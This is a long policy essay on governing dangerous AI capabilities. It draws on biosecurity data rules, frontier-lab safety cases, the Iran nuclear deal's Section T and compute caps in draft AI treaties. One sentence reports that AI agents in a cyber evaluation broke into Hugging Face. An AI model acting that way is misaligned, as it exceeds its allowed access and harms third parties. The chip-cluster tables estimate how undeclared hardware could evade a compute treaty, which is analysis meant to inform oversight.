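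Reviewers could apply a data rule before training, with less guesswork than forecasting a model's capabilities would require. But the rule assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous skill. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements in the higher levels. They say their scheme would need revision if models learned to generalise from such limited data. The restricted levels cover only viruses, which leaves data on bacteria at Level 0.

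Cyber capability would be even harder to control by restricting data, since a model can learn from ordinary software how to find flaws. The hospital's scans would also be open, and restricting them wouldn't affect the training method.

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of training data would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. This is a serious objection to Level 1, which covers sequences from a very wide range of viruses, but a weaker one to Level 4, which covers only a small class of experimental results.

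### A review before the model exists

Hanke and colleagues combine the capability and data definitions. Their proposed review would begin if developers could reasonably expect a capability of concern, or if they planned to train on data from Levels 1 to 4. In a university, the lead scientist would flag the project and a review board would then handle the review, much as in the life sciences. Funders could also demand a review, and companies would need their own boards.

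Reviewers can often predict what a biological model will be able to do, because its developers build it for a particular job. For example, researchers designed EVEScape to predict which viral mutations would escape immunity, so a reviewer could have recognised the capability from the project plan. A foundation model's capabilities are much harder to predict, because developers train it broadly so that others can adapt it to many tasks.

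The reviewers would then score the risk. The score would rise with the number and severity of the expected capabilities, the range of pathogens they applied to, and how openly the developers planned to release the model. The reviewers would score the benefits separately, based on whether the model had a near-term use in public health and whether a safer project could achieve the same thing. Hanke and colleagues give no formula for combining the two scores, and say that experts still have to develop one.

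Most projects that triggered a review would become controlled research. Reviewers might ask developers to leave out some training data or keep the model on a secure server. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for finished tools, with access depending on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. As a last resort, reviewers could recommend against building the model.

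Early review matters because developers often publish a model's weights (its parameters), which anyone can then copy and alter. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Their proposal relies on lead scientists to report their projects, even though a review might delay them. They suggest two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous register of decisions. These measures should make decisions more consistent but won't reveal unreported projects. They also propose starting with voluntary reviews. The US policy issued in July 2026, a few weeks after their paper, left almost all computational work unrestricted.

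### Company thresholds and restricted release

AI companies already review their own models, mainly by assessing their capabilities. Their safety policies typically specify when they will test a model and what they will do if its safeguards are inadequate, including halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under Google DeepMind's plan, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), internal councils approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold.

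Pannu and colleagues quote an early version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which a model could reach the highest level, "critical", by giving anyone enough help to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Anthropic's early threshold compared accuracy on a set of bioweapons questions with accuracy using Google alone, but the company did not disclose the questions. Some companies say that publishing their biological tests would spread dangerous information. Pannu and colleagues suggest that the companies share the tests privately with one another and with governments.

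The companies choose most of these rules themselves, although the law now overlaps with some of them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI describes its separate Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally.

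On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined under its Preparedness Framework that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

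Axios reported in September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that OpenAI had confirmed the critical rating on the 1st and said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Restricting access this way protects outsiders from misuse of the model, but only after the company has created the capability. Until then, outsiders depend on the company's own security.

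### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI moved the point of review back into training with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful results, such as code that passes a test. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to amount to a safety case, though it calls this an "aspirational north star".

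*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. A safety case for training has to cover a system that is still changing. OpenAI admits that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

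OpenAI's training safety guidelines ask for evidence on how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another employee then writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

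By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back. These powers are stronger than those a university committee normally has over an experiment, and they apply earlier than a release threshold. But every person with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines allow auditors to check the evidence, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees some decisions, but no outside body can refuse permission.

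OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would extend the idea to other companies. The first shared check would test how well people can monitor a model, though the proposal does not yet set a passing standard, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

### Can trial runs replace prediction?

A reviewer who read the H5N1 research plans early enough would have learned what the teams wanted the virus to do. A committee reading the plan for a general language model could only guess whether the model would become skilled at something like planning a biological attack, because the developer wants it to improve at almost everything and such skills can appear without anyone intending them.

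The usual reply is that reviewers need not guess, because developers can train a model partway, test it and ask permission to continue. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was both applicant and reviewer, but an outside body could follow the same steps.

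The approach depends first on the size of the steps. OpenAI's original framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as raw operations. If a developer adopted the hospital team's method, which needs a third of the compute, a run with the same number of operations would have three times the effective compute and would be due for a test.

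Another forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. With tests at every fivefold increase, the whole change could happen between one test and the next, but tests at every doubling would fall at least twice during it. Testing at every doubling is safer but much slower, because it would require six intermediate rounds of testing over a hundredfold increase, compared with two at fivefold steps.

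Frequent testing helps only if the tests cover the right failures. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let some staff use a model designed to work on long tasks in July 2026 and found failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests and restored limited use. The staged release worked, since the failures appeared while few people had access.

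A trial can also cause the harm it was meant to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as METR reported the following month. OpenAI has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and that frontier training should have no live internet access.

Staged approval can therefore reasonably replace prediction when a capability grows gradually, the tests measure it and the trial is well contained. It would do nothing about the hospital team's method, because the scan reader could pass every test.

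### Defensive and safety research

Review also delays people working on defences. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict immune escape and speed up vaccine development, according to Chan and colleagues. Immune escape is also on Pannu and colleagues' list of concerns, and a rule restricting the capability would affect vaccine designers first. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects AI models to do most defensive work soon. Its tighter controls caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security.

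Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises the case of COVID-19, which this exemption has to handle. The exemption would free data on the new virus only after somebody had declared the outbreak significant, which might take weeks. Data on related viruses, collected before the outbreak, would apparently stay restricted, even though vaccine designers would want it immediately.

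In ordinary times, the same proposal would give researchers fast decisions and a right of appeal. By contrast, committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have little chance to challenge a refusal. OpenAI took another approach in August by moving safety and alignment work to its secured systems first, which gave safety researchers priority without exempting them from the controls.

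A general exemption for defensive research would be easy to abuse, since anyone can describe a project as defensive. It would also be hard to define, because safety researchers sometimes have to produce the capability they want to prevent. For example, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. Another team then trained the model on 110 harmful human viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify Covid-19 variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that leaving out data alone is not enough protection. The triggers that Hanke and colleagues propose would have required a review of that experiment too.

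## Nuclear limits on enrichment and on weapons research

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), limited both an input and a field of research, so it offers some evidence on how the two kinds of limit work together. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted caps on enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and gave up several kinds of weaponisation research, which is work on turning nuclear material into an explosive device. The other parties lifted sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance, and a Joint Commission of all the parties handled approvals and disputes.

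### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%.

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas made from uranium and fluorine, very fast inside a cylinder. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine makes little difference, so a plant links many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

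Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant that removed 809 of the others and kept all seven would reach 3.67%, the limit in the Iran deal. It would have to remove only 183 more to get close to 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a country with a large store of reactor fuel has still done most of the work of making bomb material.

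### How three caps set the breakout time

Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67% for 15 years. For the same period, Iran could keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, and had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, all at the Natanz plant. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, an underground site where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years. The surplus machines went into storage under continuous monitoring. Civilian reactors kept their supply because finished Russian fuel assemblies for Russian-built reactors did not count towards the 300 kg.

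Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after it stops complying. It roughly equals the remaining enrichment work divided by the work the centrifuges can do each day. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile kept the remaining work large, while the cap on centrifuges limited the work Iran could do each day. By the IAEA's measure, a full stockpile would have held less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to start partly from natural uranium.

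Each cap depended on the others. An unlimited stock of 3.67% uranium would have let Iran start with most of the enrichment work for a weapon already done, and unlimited centrifuges would have let it finish the rest quickly. The deal does not specify a breakout time, but the Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to at least a year. These estimates did not include the time Iran would then need to build a weapon.

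A one-year breakout time gave the other parties time to react. Under the deal, a dispute over access to a suspected site could last up to 24 days. A complaint could then spend 35 days with the Joint Commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board, after which the UN Security Council had 30 days to act before sanctions returned. In sequence, these steps take 89 days, about as long as the earlier breakout time. A government could have responded faster on its own, but the agreed procedure would have been nearly useless without the longer warning.

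The cap on Iran's centrifuges was due to expire five years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile, so breakout time, and the warning it gave, could have started to shrink after the tenth year even if Iran had kept every promise.

### Research that could undo the caps

A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment much less if somebody invents a better centrifuge, so the negotiators also limited centrifuge research. For ten years Iran could test only four newer models with uranium, singly or in small cascades. It could begin testing groups of up to 30 of the two most advanced models after eight and a half years. The pipework for those two models had to remix the enriched and depleted gas, so that engineers could measure the machines' performance without accumulating enriched uranium.

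Iran could still design new types of centrifuge on computers, including at universities, but the Joint Commission had to approve a design before it became a prototype for mechanical testing. This left theoretical work unrestricted and applied the control at a stage where inspectors could find a physical machine.

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on computing power in roughly the way that better centrifuges weaken a limit on the number of centrifuges. The Iranian solution is hard to copy because testing a new training method may need only the computers that a laboratory already has. A developer also can't easily separate what it learns from what it produces, since the knowledge is often the valuable part.

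Bomb makers can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. Iran agreed to redesign its Arak research reactor to produce less of it and to ship the used fuel abroad. For 15 years, Iran would do no research on uranium or plutonium metal, or on extracting plutonium from used fuel (except for separating medical and industrial isotopes from certain targets). The one exception to the ban on metal research was that, after ten years, Iran could ask the Joint Commission to approve work on small quantities of uranium metal fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

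### The four items of Section T

The limits on uranium and plutonium would not stop a team from designing a bomb while it waited for the material. If it finished the design during the years of compliance, the one-year breakout time would cover most of the remaining work. Section T of Annex I addressed this with four items, none of which requires nuclear material.

| Activity | Status under Section T |
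|---|---|
| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | Banned outright |
| Multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive device | Banned unless the Joint Commission approves a non-nuclear purpose, with monitoring |
| Explosive diagnostic equipment, such as certain cameras, suitable for developing such a device | Banned unless the Joint Commission approves a non-nuclear purpose, with monitoring |
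| Explosively driven neutron sources, and specialised materials for them | Banned outright |

Iran could not design, develop, acquire or use any of these, or manufacture the three kinds of hardware. Research on computer models and neutron sources was banned, while research on detonation systems and diagnostic equipment was controlled. Civilian use probably explains the difference. For example, Blanc (2017) says in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems.

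The scope of the two controlled items depends largely on the phrase "suitable for". A camera that records ordinary explosions might or might not be good enough for weapons work, and Section T gives no measurements for deciding. The section also has no end date, unlike the caps on enrichment.

Section T also does not describe how inspectors would search for forbidden work. It mentions monitoring only for equipment that the Joint Commission has approved. Other parts of the annex give detailed measures for uranium and centrifuges, including electronic seals, instruments that measure enrichment as it happens, 20 years of checks on centrifuge rotor tubes and 25 years of monitoring for uranium ore concentrate.

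### The verification dispute of 2017

In 2017, opponents of the deal used this gap to argue that the IAEA lacked either the authority or the means to verify Section T. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, told Reuters that September that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the parties would help. The agency had nonetheless reported in August that it was verifying Iran's commitments under Section T.

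The IAEA's senior technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to make a baseline declaration listing any earlier work or equipment that Section T now prohibited, so that inspectors could compare later findings with it. They reportedly also wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for the equipment that should cause concern. Russia resisted new tools made for Section T because it had long worried that the agency would extend its mandate beyond checking nuclear material into disarmament.

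Blanc, who had worked on implementing the deal at the US State Department, thought the inspectors could manage without either. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than its basic inspections do. Blanc said the agency believed the protocol covered roughly 90 to 95 percent of its task under Section T. For the rest, inspectors could use the deal's own procedure for demanding access to both military and civilian sites, and no case had yet required more than that.

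Blanc reports the percentage as the agency's rough belief and gives no calculation. It describes how much of the task the inspectors had the legal powers to perform, which is different from their chance of finding a violation. For example, an inspector may have the right to enter a university without knowing which computer to examine.

Blanc expected a baseline declaration to be incomplete and misleading, as he thought Iran's answers had been when the IAEA investigated its past work in 2015. He considered intelligence more reliable. He was probably right about Iran's answers, but even a false declaration can be useful. If inspectors later find equipment it omitted, they have evidence of a breach without having to prove what the equipment was for.

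Blanc's objection to specifications is stronger. If the parties had agreed that equipment above a certain performance was suspicious, Iran could have bought equipment just below that level and claimed it was allowed. Inspectors might also have lost the freedom to question less capable equipment in a suspicious place. They could already consult the specifications of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries that coordinates controls on nuclear trade, without treating them as the limit of what was banned. Blanc wanted the IAEA to investigate case by case, and thought that Russia would more readily support a well-documented inquiry than a general extension of the agency's powers.

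### Do published papers reveal a violation?

Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) wrote *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation. They looked for computer models in the open scientific literature, since specifications for cameras and detonators would not have helped with these. From several hundred recent Iranian publications, they selected 157 to examine in detail because these discussed technology related to weaponisation, with an emphasis on computer modelling.

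They conclude that Iran was "likely violating" the ban on modelling. In their view, it was advancing weapons work in a decentralised way and presenting it as civilian or conventional military research. They cite work on supercomputers and researchers who modified openly available computer codes and fed experimental results into them. They describe a growing network of universities around SPND, a defence research organisation descended from Iran's weapons programme of the early 2000s. A defence ministry spokesman said in 2024 SPND had contracts with 100 universities.

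The papers are good evidence that Iran has people who could work on weapons models. They are weaker evidence of a breach, because Section T prohibits models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, whereas Gorwitz and colleagues selected papers on modelling "potentially relevant" to weapons. The same physics can apply to reactors, conventional explosives or metals under high pressure. The figure of 157 also can't show how unusual Iranian research is, because the papers were chosen for their relevance to weapons.

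Open publication is consistent with either civilian or weapons research, since a weapons scientist who needs a civilian explanation for his work might publish just as an honest engineer does. SPND has contracts at 100 universities, so even a link to it would prove little about any one paper. Blanc noted in 2017 that US intelligence had repeatedly reaffirmed its finding that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, including the activities that Section T later covered. That finding can't rule out work in later years. But to show a violation rather than only a capability, an investigator would need to know what the researchers had simulated, which means seeing unpublished code, inputs and results.

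### The deal after the snapback

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to them.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, once a party complains of serious non-performance, the old sanctions return unless the Security Council passes a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. This reverses the usual effect of the veto, which a permanent member can use to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. The Europeans offered to delay for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and joined talks with the United States, according to Reporter.gr's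 *Επαναφέρονται οι κυρώσεις του ΟΗΕ στο Ιράν* (2025), a Greek news report.

On 26 September, the Security Council rejected a resolution from Russia and China to extend the deal by six months. Sanctions from six earlier resolutions took effect again two days later, as the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in *Процедура невозврата* (2025). They include a ban on all enrichment, which on paper is stricter than the deal. Governments disagree about which limits still bind Iran. Iran, Russia and China regard the snapback as unlawful and maintain that the Security Council resolution behind the deal ended on schedule on 18 October 2025, a position set out in La Nueva Radio YA's *18 de octubre de 2025*, a Nicaraguan opinion piece.

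A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 14 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of negotiation, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium while the United States eased oil sanctions. The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the memorandum required them, and Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that they would have to wait for a final agreement, according to Mint's *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear sites will be inspected*.

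The 60 days would have ended in mid-August, but the inspectors were still waiting in late November. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, and on 13 November the agency reported that it had visited only the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* calls the 2015 agreement "now-defunct". On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

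Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In the 1,000-atom example, about 12 atoms remain at that level, and only four more must be removed to reach weapons grade. If Iran enriched the stock further, it could supply as many as ten weapons, according to *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran's Nuclear Sites*, an Associated Press report carried by The Yeshiva World. Nobody outside Iran can verify where the stock is. Grossi said in November that the agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

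The JCPOA's end is weak evidence of whether its technical limits were well chosen. The United States withdrew first, and a few months earlier Blanc had written that nobody had credibly accused Iran of prohibited weapons research. The end of the deal does show that supervision of a dangerous capability can disappear much faster than the capability itself, since Iran still had the uranium and the expertise when the inspectors had lost their access.

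### A firewall between peaceful and weapons work

The deal applied only to Iran. Most other countries have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon or specify what evidence would show that a state is trying to make one. A state can therefore enrich uranium, study explosives and build rockets, and argue, perhaps truthfully, that each activity has an ordinary purpose.

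In *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to draw the missing line. They worked on it for several years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, with technical and policy experts from states with and without nuclear weapons. Their "firewall" is a method of analysis that governments have not adopted as law.

It sorts activities into three classes. Green activities are peaceful, such as most basic reactor research in a country with a nuclear power programme. Yellow activities are dual-use, and uranium enrichment is the leading example. Red activities have only weapons uses. Analysts then give the whole programme a colour. It can be red even if no single activity is, if the combination strongly resembles a weapons programme. A green programme would continue under monitoring. More or faster yellow work would prompt requests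 for explanation, and a red result would lead to investigation.

The classification uses five tests. The IAEA already applies two of them to states' declarations about their nuclear activities, and Dalton and colleagues added the other three.

- Completeness means that the declaration includes everything it should.
- Correctness means that what it includes is accurate.
- Compatibility is the fit between an activity and its stated purpose, including its scale, timing and cost.
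- Cohesion is the extent to which separate activities connect into something like a weapons programme.
- Consistency is the extent to which the programme has the usual features of a genuine civilian one, such as safety reviews and accident liability.

High cohesion is a bad sign, whereas a high score on any of the other tests is reassuring.

To judge consistency, analysts compare the programme with practices that virtually all peaceful nuclear power programmes share. Missing activities are therefore as informative as visible ones. A country that enriches uranium for its reactors should also be preparing to make fuel from it. Similarly, a space programme without ground stations to receive satellite signals looks more like a missile programme. A state can conceal a weapons laboratory, but it would have to build a whole civilian industry to produce the activities analysts expect to see.

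Dalton and colleagues also built a trial algorithm that produces two measures. The first is how far a country has accumulated the capabilities needed for a weapon, whatever its reasons. The second is how well its activities fit their stated purposes. The algorithm gives extra weight to certain pairs of activities when they occur together. The team tested the approach on historical cases but says a usable version would need rigorous statistical work and independent trials. They would tolerate some false alarms because a bad result is meant to start a conversation rather than trigger punishment. That is reasonable for diplomacy, but a prosecutor or a sanctions committee would need a much lower error rate.

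### The five tests on an invented programme

A hypothetical country has one nuclear power station, and a foreign supplier provides the fuel under a 20-year contract. The country has just opened an enrichment plant. A state laboratory in another city develops explosives for mining and owns a flash x-ray camera to study them.

The declaration is incomplete because it omits a workshop that bought centrifuge parts, according to customs records. It is correct about the uranium at the plant, where inspectors take samples and find the declared amount, enriched to the declared level of 4%.

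The results on compatibility are mixed. The government says the enrichment plant will supply the power station, but the station already has fuel for 20 years, and the country has no factory that could turn enriched uranium into fuel. Dalton and colleagues regard fewer than ten reactors as a weak commercial reason for a country to make its own fuel. The mining laboratory's stated purpose is easier to believe, since the country has large mines and the camera suits the work.

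Cohesion changes the assessment again, because two of the laboratory's physicists also work at the enrichment agency, and the same military office funds both institutions. On consistency, the power station has an independent regulator, published safety reviews and accident insurance, while the enrichment plant has none of these.

The programme as a whole is yellow and moving towards red. This doesn't prove that the country wants a bomb, but the tests show how it could reassure others: by declaring the workshop, licensing the plant, delaying enrichment until the fuel contract is close to expiring and explaining why the physicists have two jobs. A rule modelled on Section T would have singled out the x-ray camera, which on its own has the most plausible innocent explanation of all the items.

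The tests would probably clear the hospital team if they were applied to AI, because its computing power suits a model that reads chest scans and no hidden department plans to use the results. The firewall is based on what a state is trying to do, so it offers little protection against honest research with dangerous uses elsewhere. Nuclear analysts can also draw their template from decades of civilian power programmes, but medical AI has hardly had time to develop common practices.

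### A precise list or case-by-case judgement

With a precise list, researchers know in advance what they may do, and inspectors can prove a breach by measuring equipment. Such a list also leaves less room for favouritism. Dalton and colleagues note that governments on the IAEA's board or the Security Council may be more vigilant towards an adversary than towards a friend. A state that expects to be treated as an adversary has good reason to prefer numerical limits.

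The drawback, as Blanc noted, is that work just below the line gains a kind of permission. Any limit on the size of AI training runs has the same weakness. Lists also become outdated as technology changes, and evaders can use a published list to learn what to avoid. Dalton and colleagues withheld some of their specifications and telling combinations. They suggest that disclosing a method only in general terms would make it harder to game, but concede that this might also make it a weaker deterrent to cheating.

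Case-by-case judgement avoids those problems by moving the decision to a committee, which then has to be trustworthy and quick. Under the JCPOA, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could decide how to settle a dispute over access, so the United States, its three European allies and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. This prevented deadlock, though Iran could hardly have seen the commission as neutral. Case-by-case judgement also leaves researchers less certain about what is allowed, as American biologists have found with the July 2026 policy, which does not define "substantial risk".

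Section T combined the two approaches. It named four subjects, which told Iranian physicists roughly what work was risky, but left the meaning of "suitable for" to judgement. It also offered advance approval for detonation systems and diagnostic equipment, so honest users could be certain they were complying even though the rule was vague. The parties could have added specifications by stating that equipment above a threshold always needed approval and that inspectors could still ask about equipment below it. Blanc's objection is decisive against a list that defines the whole offence, but much weaker against one that only sets a minimum for what the rule covers.

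The combination works best for hardware. Inspectors can measure and count cameras, then check a year later whether they have moved. A computer model has no comparable specification, since researchers can change its purpose by changing the material or shape it simulates. For research that is mostly code, as most AI research is, a list can name the forbidden purpose, but someone still has to judge whether a particular piece of work serves it.

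## Limits on computing power, and whether they are enough alone

A limit on computing power needs less judgement than a ban on research for certain purposes, because inspectors can count chips. Most draft AI treaties therefore start with computing power. They borrow three features from the enrichment limits in the Iran deal: a scarce input that inspectors can measure, a number that nobody may exceed, and a supply chain narrow enough to watch.

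Advanced AI chips are scarce because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

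The nuclear model also provides for civilian users. The United States pursues arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive fuel for their power stations and agree not to enrich uranium themselves, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a company might have to move a small cluster of chips into a monitored data centre, but it would keep ownership of the chips and still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

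### The thresholds in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues divide new training runs into three bands.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned must report the run in advance and hand over the code and access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and monitoring continues during the run.
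- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people running the published models, but they might stop people improving them much. The limit serves roughly the same purpose as the cap on Iran's uranium stockpile, because developers have already done most of the work on an existing model.

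The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is about a third of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of its time. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can predict that confidently before training. They also favour a numerical limit because it leaves less to argue about, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The developer of a very large medical model could apply for an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology and self-driving vehicles even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

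Other drafts have very different thresholds. In the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the ban starts anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Laws have been milder than these proposed bans. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and an order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The thousandfold spread between the proposed bans suggests that little is known about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and give it as their reason for choosing a low threshold.

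### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on total operations would be hard to enforce if anyone could own a large cluster privately. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between machines (above 25 gigabits a second in total) or work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

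The figure of 16 chips makes sense only in combination with the FLOP thresholds. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that speed, 10²² operations take about 18 days, and 10²⁴ take about five years. This assumes that the chips run continuously without faults, that the job divides well among them, and that the owner never adds more chips.

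Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume chips running at 50% of rated speed and using 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Rule-makers should probably plan around the shorter times, since someone trying to break the rule would choose the faster arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues consider it "somewhat impractical" to reach the training ban's threshold of 10²⁴ with 16 chips. That is fair, but less so for the post-training ban's threshold of 10²³, which the same cluster would reach in about six months on the slower assumptions and ten weeks on the faster ones. Someone could download a strong open model, buy $500,000 of hardware and break the agreement within a year without owning a cluster that had to be declared.

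Larger hidden clusters would be much quicker. The times below use the slower assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still detect most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size, so a cluster of 1,000 could escape satellite detection and complete a prohibited run in a month. The draft's limit would have to rely on sales records, tracking and domestic police work much more than on satellites.

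### How better methods wear down a fixed threshold

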